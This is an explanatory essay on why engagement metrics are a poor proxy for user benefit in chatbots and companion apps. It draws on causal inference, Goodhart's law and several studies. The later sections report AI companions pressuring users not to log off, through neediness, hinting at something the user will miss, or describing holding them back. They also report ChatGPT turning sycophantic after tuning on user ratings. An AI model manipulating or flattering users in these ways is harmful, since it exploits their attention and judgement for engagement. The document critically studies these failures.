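# Engagement as a Proxy for Benefit in Consumer AI Products

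## What engagement metrics record and what counts as benefit

Engagement is how much and how willingly people use a product, as measured by the hours they spend with it, the messages they send, how often they come back and how highly they rate it. Companies that sell chatbots, AI companions and home robots judge their products largely by such measures, treating engagement as a proxy for benefit. A proxy is a measure used in place of the outcome of interest because it is quicker or cheaper to collect. Benefit here means the difference a product makes to a person's life or abilities, compared with not having it. The proxy seems reasonable because people tend to stop using things that are no use to them. But server logs can't measure benefit, because they don't record how the same person would have fared without the product.

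### The dashboard of a companion app

The Shanghai company MiniMax runs Talkie, an app in which people chat with AI characters. In China the app is called Xingye. To list its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, MiniMax had to publish operating figures, so outsiders can see much of what its managers see. According to its draft prospectus, Talkie and Xingye together averaged 20.05 million monthly active users over the first nine months of 2025, up from 14.7 million in 2024 and 2.9 million in 2023. About 1.39 million users paid for something during those nine months.

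The threshold for counting as a "monthly active user" is very low. MiniMax's *Glossary of Technical Terms* defines the metric as the number of devices that performed at least one action in the app during the month, plus the number of accounts that logged in on the web. The figure for a longer period is the average of the monthly totals. Someone who opened Talkie once by mistake counts the same as someone who talks to a character for four hours a night, and a person with a phone and a tablet can count twice. Other companies count accounts rather than devices, so totals from different firms are not strictly comparable.

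The prospectus also gives a rough idea of how many people try the app and leave. By the end of September 2025, Talkie and Xingye had accumulated 147.1 million users since launch, about seven times the number active in an average month. Companies track this more precisely as retention, the share of a starting group who are active again after a set number of days. For example, seven-day retention could be the percentage of people active on 1 March who were also active on 8 March. The percentage is far lower when the starting group includes only people who have just installed the app than when it includes all active users, because most of the people active on any given day are regulars.

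Daily active users are the same head count taken over one day. Dividing the daily count by the monthly one gives a ratio that the industry calls stickiness. *AI App Mobile Intelligence* (2026), a public dashboard that compares ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude using data from the market-research firm Sensor Tower, has a panel for this ratio alongside minutes per day, minutes per session and sessions per day. Multiplying the ratio by 30 gives the number of days in the month on which the average user showed up. An app with 20 million monthly users and 5 million on a typical day has a stickiness of 25%, or seven and a half days per user. That average could come from every user visiting about twice a week, or from 22% visiting every day and the rest only once that month.

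Software measures session length by starting a clock when someone opens the app and stopping it when they leave or after a fixed period of inactivity. Total time divided by the number of sessions gives the average session length, and total time divided by the number of users gives the average time per person. Karandeep Anand, chief executive of the companion service Character.AI, has put its average at 80 minutes a day. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* compares this with 95 minutes for TikTok, 84 for YouTube and 70 for Instagram. A daily average is lower if it includes people who didn't use the app that day.

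Many chatbots put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, and the approval rate is the number of thumbs up divided by the total number of ratings. Rating is optional, so the rate covers only the replies that people chose to rate, and it records their opinion within moments of reading. Researchers more often use the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire of ten statements such as "I thought the system was easy to use", which people mark from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five statements are favourable and five unfavourable. The scorer subtracts 1 from each favourable answer, subtracts each unfavourable answer from 5, adds up the ten results and multiplies by 2.5. This gives a score from 0 to 100, which is not a percentage. A person who answers 3 to everything gets 50. The scale is a decent measure of whether people find a product easy to operate, but a product can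 score well without benefiting them.

### Why companies rely on these figures

Companies use engagement metrics mostly because the data is already available. Their servers log usage anyway, and they can see how a product change affects it the next day. Finding out whether Talkie makes its users less lonely would take months, a few hundred volunteers and a comparison group that agrees not to use it.

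Usage is also closely tied to revenue. Talkie and Xingye earned US$18.75 million in the nine months to September 2025. Of that, US$11.2 million came from advertising, and MiniMax books advertising revenue when a user views or clicks an advert. Subscriptions brought in US$6.6 million and in-app purchases just under US$1 million. Most of the product's income therefore rises almost automatically with time spent in the app. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) cites "higher user engagement" as one reason why revenue from its consumer products doubled to US$42.6 million, though that total also covers its video generator and other apps.

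The link between engagement and revenue is looser for a product that carries little advertising. *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*, by the investment-research firm Sacra, reports roughly 20 million monthly users and an estimated US$30 million in recurring revenue, or about US$1.50 per user. Because the service's computing bill grows with every message, a heavy user who never pays costs the company money.

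User counts have become goals in their own right. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users as AI rivalry* (Hess, 2026) reported in late July 2026 that ChatGPT was only then about to reach one billion weekly users, a target OpenAI had meant to hit by the end of 2025. By December 2026 it had passed 1.2 billion, more than 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese outlet DoNews in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. These numbers are informative, because people know a good deal about their own lives, and a person who keeps paying for something is giving up other things to have it. But they don't show what those 1.2 billion people would have done otherwise, or how that would have turned out.

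### Benefit as a comparison

Suppose someone installs Talkie in March, after a breakup, and feels much better by June. The app's benefit is the difference between how they are doing in June and how they would have been doing then without it, not the change since March. If Y₁ is how the person is doing with the product and Y₀ is how they would be doing without it, the benefit is Y₁ − Y₀, but only one of these outcomes ever happens.

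This rules out the two easiest ways of measuring it. People recover from breakups, and they tend to reach for a companion when they feel worst, so a before-and-after comparison will usually make the app look more helpful than it is. Comparing users with people who never installed it can make it look less helpful than it is. If lonely people are more likely to download a companion, its users will look lonelier than everyone else even if it helps them. Another group has to stand in for the missing June, and it needs to resemble the users in every way that matters except having the app.

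An app's measured benefit also depends on what the person would do without it. Someone without Talkie might call a sister, go to bed early, or open Character.AI instead, and Talkie could look good compared with one of these and poor compared with another. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, raise this problem about research on AI in education. Some trials in that field compare an AI tutor with a strong alternative, such as human tutoring or a well-run active class, so a difference near zero can mean that both work.

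### Four classes of outcome

The comparison also needs something to compare. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, a trial of a home robot with autistic children, sort outcomes into four classes that evaluations of such products often run together. The scheme carries over to other consumer AI without much trouble. For a companion app it might look like this:

| Class | Example | Where the data come from |
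| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement | A student chats with a character for 45 minutes a day and finds the app easy to use | The company's logs, ratings |
| Feelings during or just after use | The student is less anxious after a chat than after an evening without one | Questionnaires, with a comparison group |
| Transfer to life without the product | The student starts more conversations with classmates | Tests, observers, reports from family or friends |
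| Sharing of time and attention | The student rings friends less often, or watches less television | Time diaries, phone logs |

In this scheme, enjoyment counts as engagement because it is a judgment of the interaction. A drop in anxiety is a change in the person and can be a benefit in itself. A calmer evening, for example, is worth having even if it leads to nothing else, provided the person would otherwise have been more anxious.

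Transfer occurs when a gain made with the product carries over to settings where the product is absent. With the robot, for example, a child who has practised naming feelings in pictures might then notice that a parent is upset. Products that promise to teach something, or to build confidence with other people, succeed only if transfer occurs. Measurements taken while the product is switched on cannot show whether it has.

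One way a product can change how people spend their time is displacement, in which using the product replaces another activity, such as asking a friend for help. Whether displacement is good or bad depends on the activity replaced, which might be time with friends or scrolling through videos. Meng and colleagues point out that establishing displacement in the strict sense requires time-use records or device logs. A company's own logs are of little help because they cover only what happens in its app, so an hour on Talkie looks the same whatever it replaced.

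### How a trial estimates benefit

In one experiment, for example, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. Some could use ChatGPT or any other generative AI, while the rest could use only traditional resources. Everyone then took a knowledge test without any help, and another about a week later.

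For each time slot, the researchers randomly assigned students to computers in two rooms, then randomly picked which room would allow AI. Random assignment balances the groups, on average, in everything else, including ability, motivation, fondness for chatbots, and things nobody thought to measure. The students without AI are the control group, and their average score estimates what the other students would have scored on average without AI. This is the missing Y₀, which can be estimated for the group but not known for any one student.

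On the first test, the control group averaged 56.3%, and the students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher. Only about 70% of the students with access used the AI, but the comparison includes all of them because excluding the others would introduce self-selection bias. The 7.2 points therefore measure the effect of having access. If access had no effect on students who didn't use the AI, the effect on those who did was closer to 10 points. The test result was consistent with users' ratings, in which 88% said the AI was helpful. But the ratings had no control group, and they could have been just as high if nobody had learned anything extra.

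The 7.2-point gain comes to about a third of a question per student on the five-question test. To compare results across different tests and questionnaires, researchers divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. The gain here was 0.28 SD, which would lift a student from the middle of the control group to about its 61st percentile if scores follow a bell curve. Many papers report a measure of this kind called Cohen's d.

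When an effect is measured in standard deviations (SD), the same gap between groups looks bigger if the scores are less spread out. A week later, the students who had been allowed AI were still ahead by 3.9 points, or 0.21 SD. Their advantage had shrunk by nearly half in points but by only a quarter in SD units. The figures imply that the SD of the control group's scores fell from 26 points on the first test to about 19 on the second. Raw scores are therefore worth checking where a paper gives them.

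Finally, any estimate from a limited number of people is partly luck, since a different random assignment would have put different students in each room. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if researchers reran the trial many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true effect. For a trial that splits N people into two equal groups, the interval extends about 3.9/√N SD either side of the estimate. That is 0.12 SD with 1,000 people, 0.28 with 200 and 0.62 with 40. Adjusting for how each person scored beforehand usually narrows the interval somewhat. When the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with the product having no effect, but they do not show that the effect is zero. Values near the middle of the interval fit the data better than values near the ends. A 40-person trial that measures a gain of 0.5 SD, which would be a large effect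 for most products, would have an interval from about −0.12 to 1.12 SD.

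## Why usage can rise while benefit does not

### The case for trusting usage

Economists have long argued that a product can be judged by its use because people's choices show what they want, an idea called revealed preference. On this view, if someone opens ChatGPT every morning, that is decent evidence that its benefit to them, Y₁ − Y₀, is above zero.

The same reasoning can help estimate the benefit in dollars. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked roughly 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a sum of money (*What is Generative AI Worth?*, 2026). Each person saw one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share who refused at each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value per user, $124.50 a month. For 115 million adult users, that comes to about $172 billion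 a year. Consumers worldwide spent only around $14 billion on these tools in 2025. A later survey wave put the total at $183 billion in July 2026, although the average value per user had fallen slightly since March (Nguyen, *What is generative AI worth?*).

The survey also supports engagement as a proxy more directly. How often people used AI predicted their valuation better than anything else the researchers asked about. Regular users' median valuation was about $37 a month higher than infrequent users'.

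The distribution behind the average is lopsided. Half of all users would give up AI for a month for about $11. About 12% would turn down even $500, and these users, counted at $500 each, account for nearly half of the average. No money changed hands, so these figures are guesses about what people would do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they left out possible side effects such as "digital addiction" and the loss or gain of expertise. Those omissions matter a good deal here because they are cases in which what people choose differs from what is good for them.

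### Impulsive and considered choices

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of an online platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which can observe only how long they stay. The paper introduces the model with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato crisps. The host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away.

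The user goes through a stream of items, such as posts, videos or a companion character's replies. Two "selves" share control. The considered self gets an average value v from each item while it is interested, and it stays interested after each item with probability q. For each item, the user also gives up doing something else worth W. The impulsive self considers only the current item. With probability p, the item triggers this self, and the user moves on to the next item without stopping to think. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness".

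A session then has two phases. The first lasts as long as the considered self is interested, which is 1/(1 − q) items on average, with a net gain of v − W on each. In the second phase the considered self has had enough, but it can't leave until an item fails to grip the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the phases together:

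- Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- Expected net gain = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Take v = 3 and W = 1. The table shows what happens when a platform changes the other two numbers.

| Version of the product | q | p | Items per session | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds the considered self's interest for longer | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
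| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
| Harder still | 0.80 | 0.91 | 15 | 0 |

The second and third versions both double session length, but one doubles the user's benefit and the other halves it. The platform cannot distinguish them by session length. If p goes any higher than in the last row, the considered self expects to lose by opening the app and stops opening it. Usage climbs from 5 items to 15 and then drops to zero, which resembles a heavy user suddenly deleting their account.

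The revealed-preference argument is partly correct. The considered self decides whether to start a session, so a person who keeps coming back is at least not losing by it on average, provided they can judge roughly what a session is worth. But longer sessions don't imply that users are happier.

In this model, engagement can be a misleading measure of benefit even when users don't act impulsively. A product may hold people for longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. An assistant that needs ten exchanges to settle what could take two has the same flaw. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the best content for the user only if it is more moreish, or if it has a longer span of interest and a lower value per item. They also prove that if nothing on offer is very moreish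 and all of it has about the same value per item, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best result available.

### Wanting without liking

Kleinberg and colleagues leave out one feature of addiction: past use can change how strongly a person is drawn to the next dose. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, who have studied this process since the late 1980s, distinguish wanting, the drive to seek an experience again, from liking, the pleasure it gives. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence that wanting and liking depend on different brain systems.

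The idea came from an unexpected experimental result. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the brain's reward areas stopped seeking food and would not eat on their own. But when researchers put something sweet in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as normal rats do. They still liked sugar but no longer wanted it. In addiction, on this theory, repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems over-responsive to anything associated with the drug, so they want the drug more without liking it more. The change can last for years after they stop using it.

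In a study that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for saline or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said both buttons were worthless and thought they were trying them equally, yet they pressed the cocaine button more. Anyone relying on revealed preference would have concluded from the button presses that they were enjoying the cocaine.

The theory allows wanting to grow even when pleasure doesn't fade. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. Return visits are closer to a measure of wanting and thumbs-up ratings to a measure of liking, so a product could keep excellent ratings while its users returned more and more often for reasons that had little to do with enjoyment.

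It is uncertain how far this theory applies to consumer software. Robinson and Berridge developed it for drugs, and even among people who try heroin, only 25–40% become addicted. They now think it also fits some people with compulsive gambling or binge eating, based mostly on brain scans. Applying it to chatbots is more speculative, although *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports some separation of wanting and liking in a four-week trial. For most users, ordinary impulsiveness is probably the better explanation.

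### What the product replaces

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, W stands for everything a person gives up by staying in the app, so the net benefit of using it depends on what that use displaces. If an hour with a companion app is worth 3 to someone and the alternative is an hour of television worth 1, they are better off by 2. If the alternative is dinner with friends worth 4, they are worse off by 1. Kirk and colleagues list sleep, exercise and socialising among the things that heavy phone use can displace.

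A person who weighed the effects correctly would go to dinner with a friend instead of staying home to use an AI app. But the app is available at once and takes no arranging, while the harm from skipping dinner appears slowly. Missing one dinner hardly matters, and neither does a student handing one essay to a chatbot. The friendship or the writing skill weakens over months, and by then it is hard to trace the loss to any one dinner or essay.

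The model treats W as fixed, but a product can change it. If a heavy user's friends gradually stop calling and W falls from 1 to 0.5, the net gain per session in the first row of the table above rises from 10 to 12.5. The gain rises because the person has less to go back to, not because the app has improved, yet a survey like Brynjolfsson and colleagues' would record a higher valuation. Similarly, someone who can no longer write a decent letter unaided would ask for more money to give up ChatGPT.

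Usage can also fall because a product worked. A good maths tutor leaves the student able to solve problems alone, which raises W and lowers the value of the next session. Benefit is defined by comparison with never having had the product, so it can be smaller or larger than what a long-standing user would lose by giving it up today. Experiments that take products away have measured some of these shifts in how people spend their time.

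### Products people use because others do

A person's alternatives also depend on what everyone else is doing. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied this with more than 1,000 American college students, using real payments, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024). They first asked how much a student would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. Users wanted an average of $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. By the usual reading of revealed preference, both apps make their users considerably better off.

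The researchers then asked about a deactivation covering all participating students at the university, including the person answering. The average TikTok user would pay $24 to make this happen, and the average Instagram user would pay $6. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's existence. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product they would prefer didn't exist, because being the only one without it is worse.

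If TikTok's existence is worth −$24 to the average user, and quitting alone would cost that user a further $55, then being left out while others stay is worth about −$79 over four weeks. Avoiding that loss keeps people on the app, but the loss is not a benefit of TikTok. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among users who wanted the platforms gone, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

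The dollar amounts are less certain than the overall pattern. Only about half of the students who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have been unusually keen to quit. The campus-wide shutdown would go ahead only if two-thirds of students signed up, and participants put the chance of that at about 45%. When TikTok users were asked directly whether they would prefer a world without it, 33% said yes, compared with the 60% whose valuations implied it. The method doesn't make every product look like a trap, though, since it gave a clearly positive value for map apps.

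Private chats with an AI character probably create little pressure of this kind, since a non-user misses nothing that friends are sharing, but using AI for homework does create it. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked parents what they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their teenager. The average rose by more than 60% when the share of other teenagers using AI went from 20% to 80%. Some parents also read about an experiment in which students who had used AI freely scored nearly 20% lower on a later test without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about how AI affects children's skills, and 57% of them preferred a world in which no students could use it, compared with 44% of the other parents. Yet they were willing to pay just as much for the subscription, so a company's sales would not have reflected their change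 of mind.

The same doubt applies to Brynjolfsson and colleagues' valuations. They asked people to imagine giving up AI while their classmates and coworkers keep it, so some of the $172 billion may reflect the wish not to fall behind, though nobody has yet measured how much.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Waiting to see whether a drug prevents deaths can take years, so trials often measure something quicker, such as blood pressure or tumour size. This stand-in is a surrogate endpoint. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out what it takes for one to be valid:

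1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the outcome that matters.
3. The surrogate predicts that outcome.
4. Once the surrogate is known, knowing which treatment a patient received adds nothing to the prediction.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet because it requires the whole effect of the treatment to pass through the surrogate. If a tutoring app is judged by minutes of use, students who spend 40 minutes on it would have to learn the same amount on average whichever version they used. That would almost certainly not be true if one version gave hints and the other gave answers.

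The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in the late 1980s, is the standard warning against relying on the third condition alone. Heart-attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die than those who don't, so doctors were prescribing two drugs that suppress the extra beats, encainide and flecainide. The investigators first gave patients the drugs and selected those whose extra beats subsided, then randomly assigned them to continue or to take a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo, so the drugs had more than doubled the death rate even though they suppressed the extra beats.

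Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can happen when the treatment has a separate effect that bypasses the surrogate, as when a heart drug itself causes a fatal rhythm. A misleading correlation can also contribute. Motivated students may both use a tutoring app more and learn more, in which case minutes of use will predict test scores well. Notifications could then add ten minutes of use a day without teaching students anything, and if those minutes came out of sleep or homework, scores could fall.

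### Choosing the winner among 100 variants

Companies try out many versions of a product and keep those that people use most, which makes usage a less reliable proxy for benefit. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern phrased it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Selection is enough to produce this effect even if no one cheats, as a small calculation shows.

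Suppose a company tests 100 variants of an app. Each variant's usage is U = B + P, where B is its benefit to users and P is its pull, meaning everything else that keeps people using it, such as a craving for more or fear of missing out. All three are measured as differences from the average variant and follow bell curves. The standard deviation is 1 for B and 3 for P, so variants differ much more in pull than in benefit.

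The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve is about 2.5 SD above average. If the company could observe B and pick the best variant, it would get a benefit of about 2.5. If it picks on usage instead, it can expect 2.5 times the correlation between B and U. The table gives this expected benefit for two cases, one where benefit and pull are unrelated and one where their correlation is −0.5.

| Step | B and P independent | B and P correlated at −0.5 |
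| --- | --- | --- |
| Covariance of B and P | 0 | −0.5 × 1 × 3 = −1.5 |
| Covariance of B and U | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| Variance of U | 1 + 9 = 10 | 1 + 9 − (2 × 1.5) = 7 |
| SD of U | 3.16 | 2.65 |
| Correlation of B and U | 1 ÷ 3.16 = 0.32 | −0.5 ÷ 2.65 = −0.19 |
| Expected benefit of the most-used variant | 2.5 × 0.32 = 0.8 | 2.5 × −0.19 = −0.5 |

With independent pull, the company still gains by following usage, but it gets less than a third of the benefit it could have had. The winning variant also has about a one-in-five chance of being worse for users than the average one. When pull and benefit are negatively correlated, the company would do better to pick a variant at random. Such a correlation is plausible wherever the features that attract people undercut the product's purpose, as when a homework helper becomes popular by giving away the answers. A benefit of −0.5 is relative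 to the average variant, so the winner may still be better than no app if the average variant helps a lot.

Testing more variants raises the expected benefit in the first case, where pull is independent of benefit, and lowers it in the second, where the two are negatively correlated. The best of 10,000 variants has usage about 3.85 SD above average, and its expected benefit is 1.2 in the first case and −0.7 in the second.

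The calculation assumes bell curves, and the results can be worse with other distributions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse the same set-up, a measure equal to the true goal plus a discrepancy. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does harm. When the goal and discrepancy are independent and both follow bell curves, even the weak form sets in very slowly. But if the discrepancy occasionally takes extreme values, and does so much more often than the goal, the strong form can appear without any initial negative correlation. Their rule of thumb for that kind of distribution is that safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995 between measure and goal. An app market might have this kind of distribution if a few designs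 turn out to be compulsive and the rest do not.

The outcome can be even worse when the discrepancy between the measure and the goal depends on the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a case in which the discrepancy tends to be large when the goal's value is low. In that case, selecting ever harder on the measure drives the goal towards zero, its lowest possible value.

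In the bell-curve example, usage is a good guide to benefit only if two conditions hold. First, the correlation between pull and benefit must not be too negative. With these SDs it has to be above −1/3, or the most-used variant will be no better than average. Second, variants must not differ much more in pull than in benefit. If pull is independent of benefit, getting 90% of the available benefit requires the SD of P to be below about 0.5, a sixth of its value in the example. A map app may well meet both conditions, since people open it to get somewhere and soon find out whether it worked. There is much less reason to assume that a companion app or a homework helper does. Usage logs record only the sum of B and P, so a company has to measure benefit separately for at least some variants to find out how the two are related.

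## Products tuned on usage and ratings

### Choosing every reply for engagement

Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with AI characters, found a way to select for engagement message by message, rather than through the slower process of testing whole variants of the app. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the method and its results on Chai's users.

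The chatbot was GPT-J, an open language model. The team first trained it on novels and other literature, because training on ordinary dialogue had made it dull. They then built a reward model, a second, smaller model that scores a draft reply by how likely it is to engage the user. Nobody had to label examples, because Chai's logs already recorded what users did next. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message. Other versions used whether the user pressed the button for a different reply, or how many stars the user gave. After that, whenever someone wrote to a character, GPT-J drafted four replies and the app showed the one with the highest score.

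Chai randomly assigned users to a chatbot with or without a reward model. The reward model lengthened the average conversation by up to 70%, measured in user messages. The gain grew by about 11 percentage points for each tenfold increase in log data, so an app with more users can lengthen conversations further.

In a separate test, the team followed new users for 30 days under three reward models, each trained to predict something different. The table shows the change compared with using no reward model.

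| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version trained to keep people talking produced the longest conversations and the smallest gain in retention. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is probably not chance. The result fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which impulse can prolong a session but considered preferences determine whether someone starts another. A simpler explanation is that people ask for a different reply when the first one is poor, and they come back to a chatbot that gives better replies.

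The paper is rough in places (a few results are still written as "X%"), but the random assignment leaves little doubt that the reward models made people talk for longer and return more often. It is unknown whether those people were better off. Irvine and colleagues recorded conversation length, requests for a different reply, star ratings and retention, but nothing about loneliness, sleep or friendships. They had already created two comparable groups, which is the hardest part of finding out. A short questionnaire on day 30, answered by people in both groups, including those who had stopped using the chatbot, would have shown whether the tuned version was better for its users than the untuned one.

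### Emotional pressure at goodbye

Some of the extra minutes in an engagement metric may come from people who were trying to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what companion apps do when a user says goodbye. In logs from three chatbots, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations.

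For their audit, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short chats, 200 on each of six apps. After four exchanges, the simulated user sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now", and two coders judged whether the app's reply applied emotional pressure. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies did. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies claimed to need the user, hinted at something the user would miss, or described the character physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs as a wellness product, used none of these tactics.

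De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour came from tuning, developers' instructions to the model or something the model picked up in training. Chai had openly tuned its chatbot for longer conversations two years earlier, yet it had the lowest rate of the five, so the link between engagement tuning and this kind of pressure isn't simple.

To find out whether the tactics work, the researchers paid 1,161 American adults to chat with an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered at random with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

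| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Physically restrains the user | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Pleads neediness | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

The paper's headline result is that manipulative farewells increase engagement by "up to 14×". The multiple is so large because most people who received a neutral farewell left. In absolute terms, the most effective reply kept people for another 82 seconds and a little over three messages. Participants had only just met Jessie, so regular companion users might respond more strongly, or might have learned to ignore such replies.

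Expected enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. When the researchers tested the most effective reply ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") again with 1,160 new participants, it raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale, but participants' expectation that continuing would be fun stayed at about 57, the same as after a neutral farewell. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which someone had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they were polite about it, as people tend to be when another person keeps them talking.

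If people acted on their stated intention to quit, the neediest and most forceful replies would eventually drive users away, and a company would see the loss in its retention figures. But the reply hinting that the user would miss something kept people chatting longest without raising their intention to quit, even though readers recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. A company that tested all six replies on both engagement and retention could easily pick that one, which, in the terms of the earlier calculation, adds pull but no apparent benefit.

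### Asking users what they want

One remedy would be to ask people what they want instead of inferring it from what they do. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the two approaches on Twitter, now called X. Twitter's algorithm chose tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with each one, for example by replying to it, retweeting it or spending at least two minutes on it. The company had found in experiments that people spent more time on the platform with this feed than with one that showed the newest tweets first.

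In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Although people spent extra time on Twitter, they wanted to see the algorithm's choices only slightly more than the newest tweets, rating them 0.06 SD higher overall. They rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower. The algorithm's selection expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 SD). It left readers somewhat angrier, but also slightly happier (0.12 SD).

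Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten tweets that each user said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but most of the improvement came from showing fewer tweets by people on the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed built on stated preferences can therefore please its readers while narrowing what they see. Breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one removed most of this problem.

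These results describe reactions to about twenty tweets at one moment, from a sample that was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. Lasting effects may be smaller. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment that changed how Facebook and Instagram ranked posts for up to three months and detected no significant effect on users' hostility towards the other political side.

### The April 2025 ChatGPT update

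OpenAI had long used its customers' judgements in training ChatGPT, and in April 2025 it gave them more weight in an update to GPT-4o, then the default model. As a result, ChatGPT became sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI described the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, at greater length, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

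In the last stage of training, OpenAI has a model write replies, scores them with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more replies like those that score well. The signals reflect qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

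The update looked good in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh those impressions against the favourable results. It gave more weight to the results and released the update, which reached all users by Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

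Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that by April 2025 the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company. According to four employees, users in the A/B test preferred the winning candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going.

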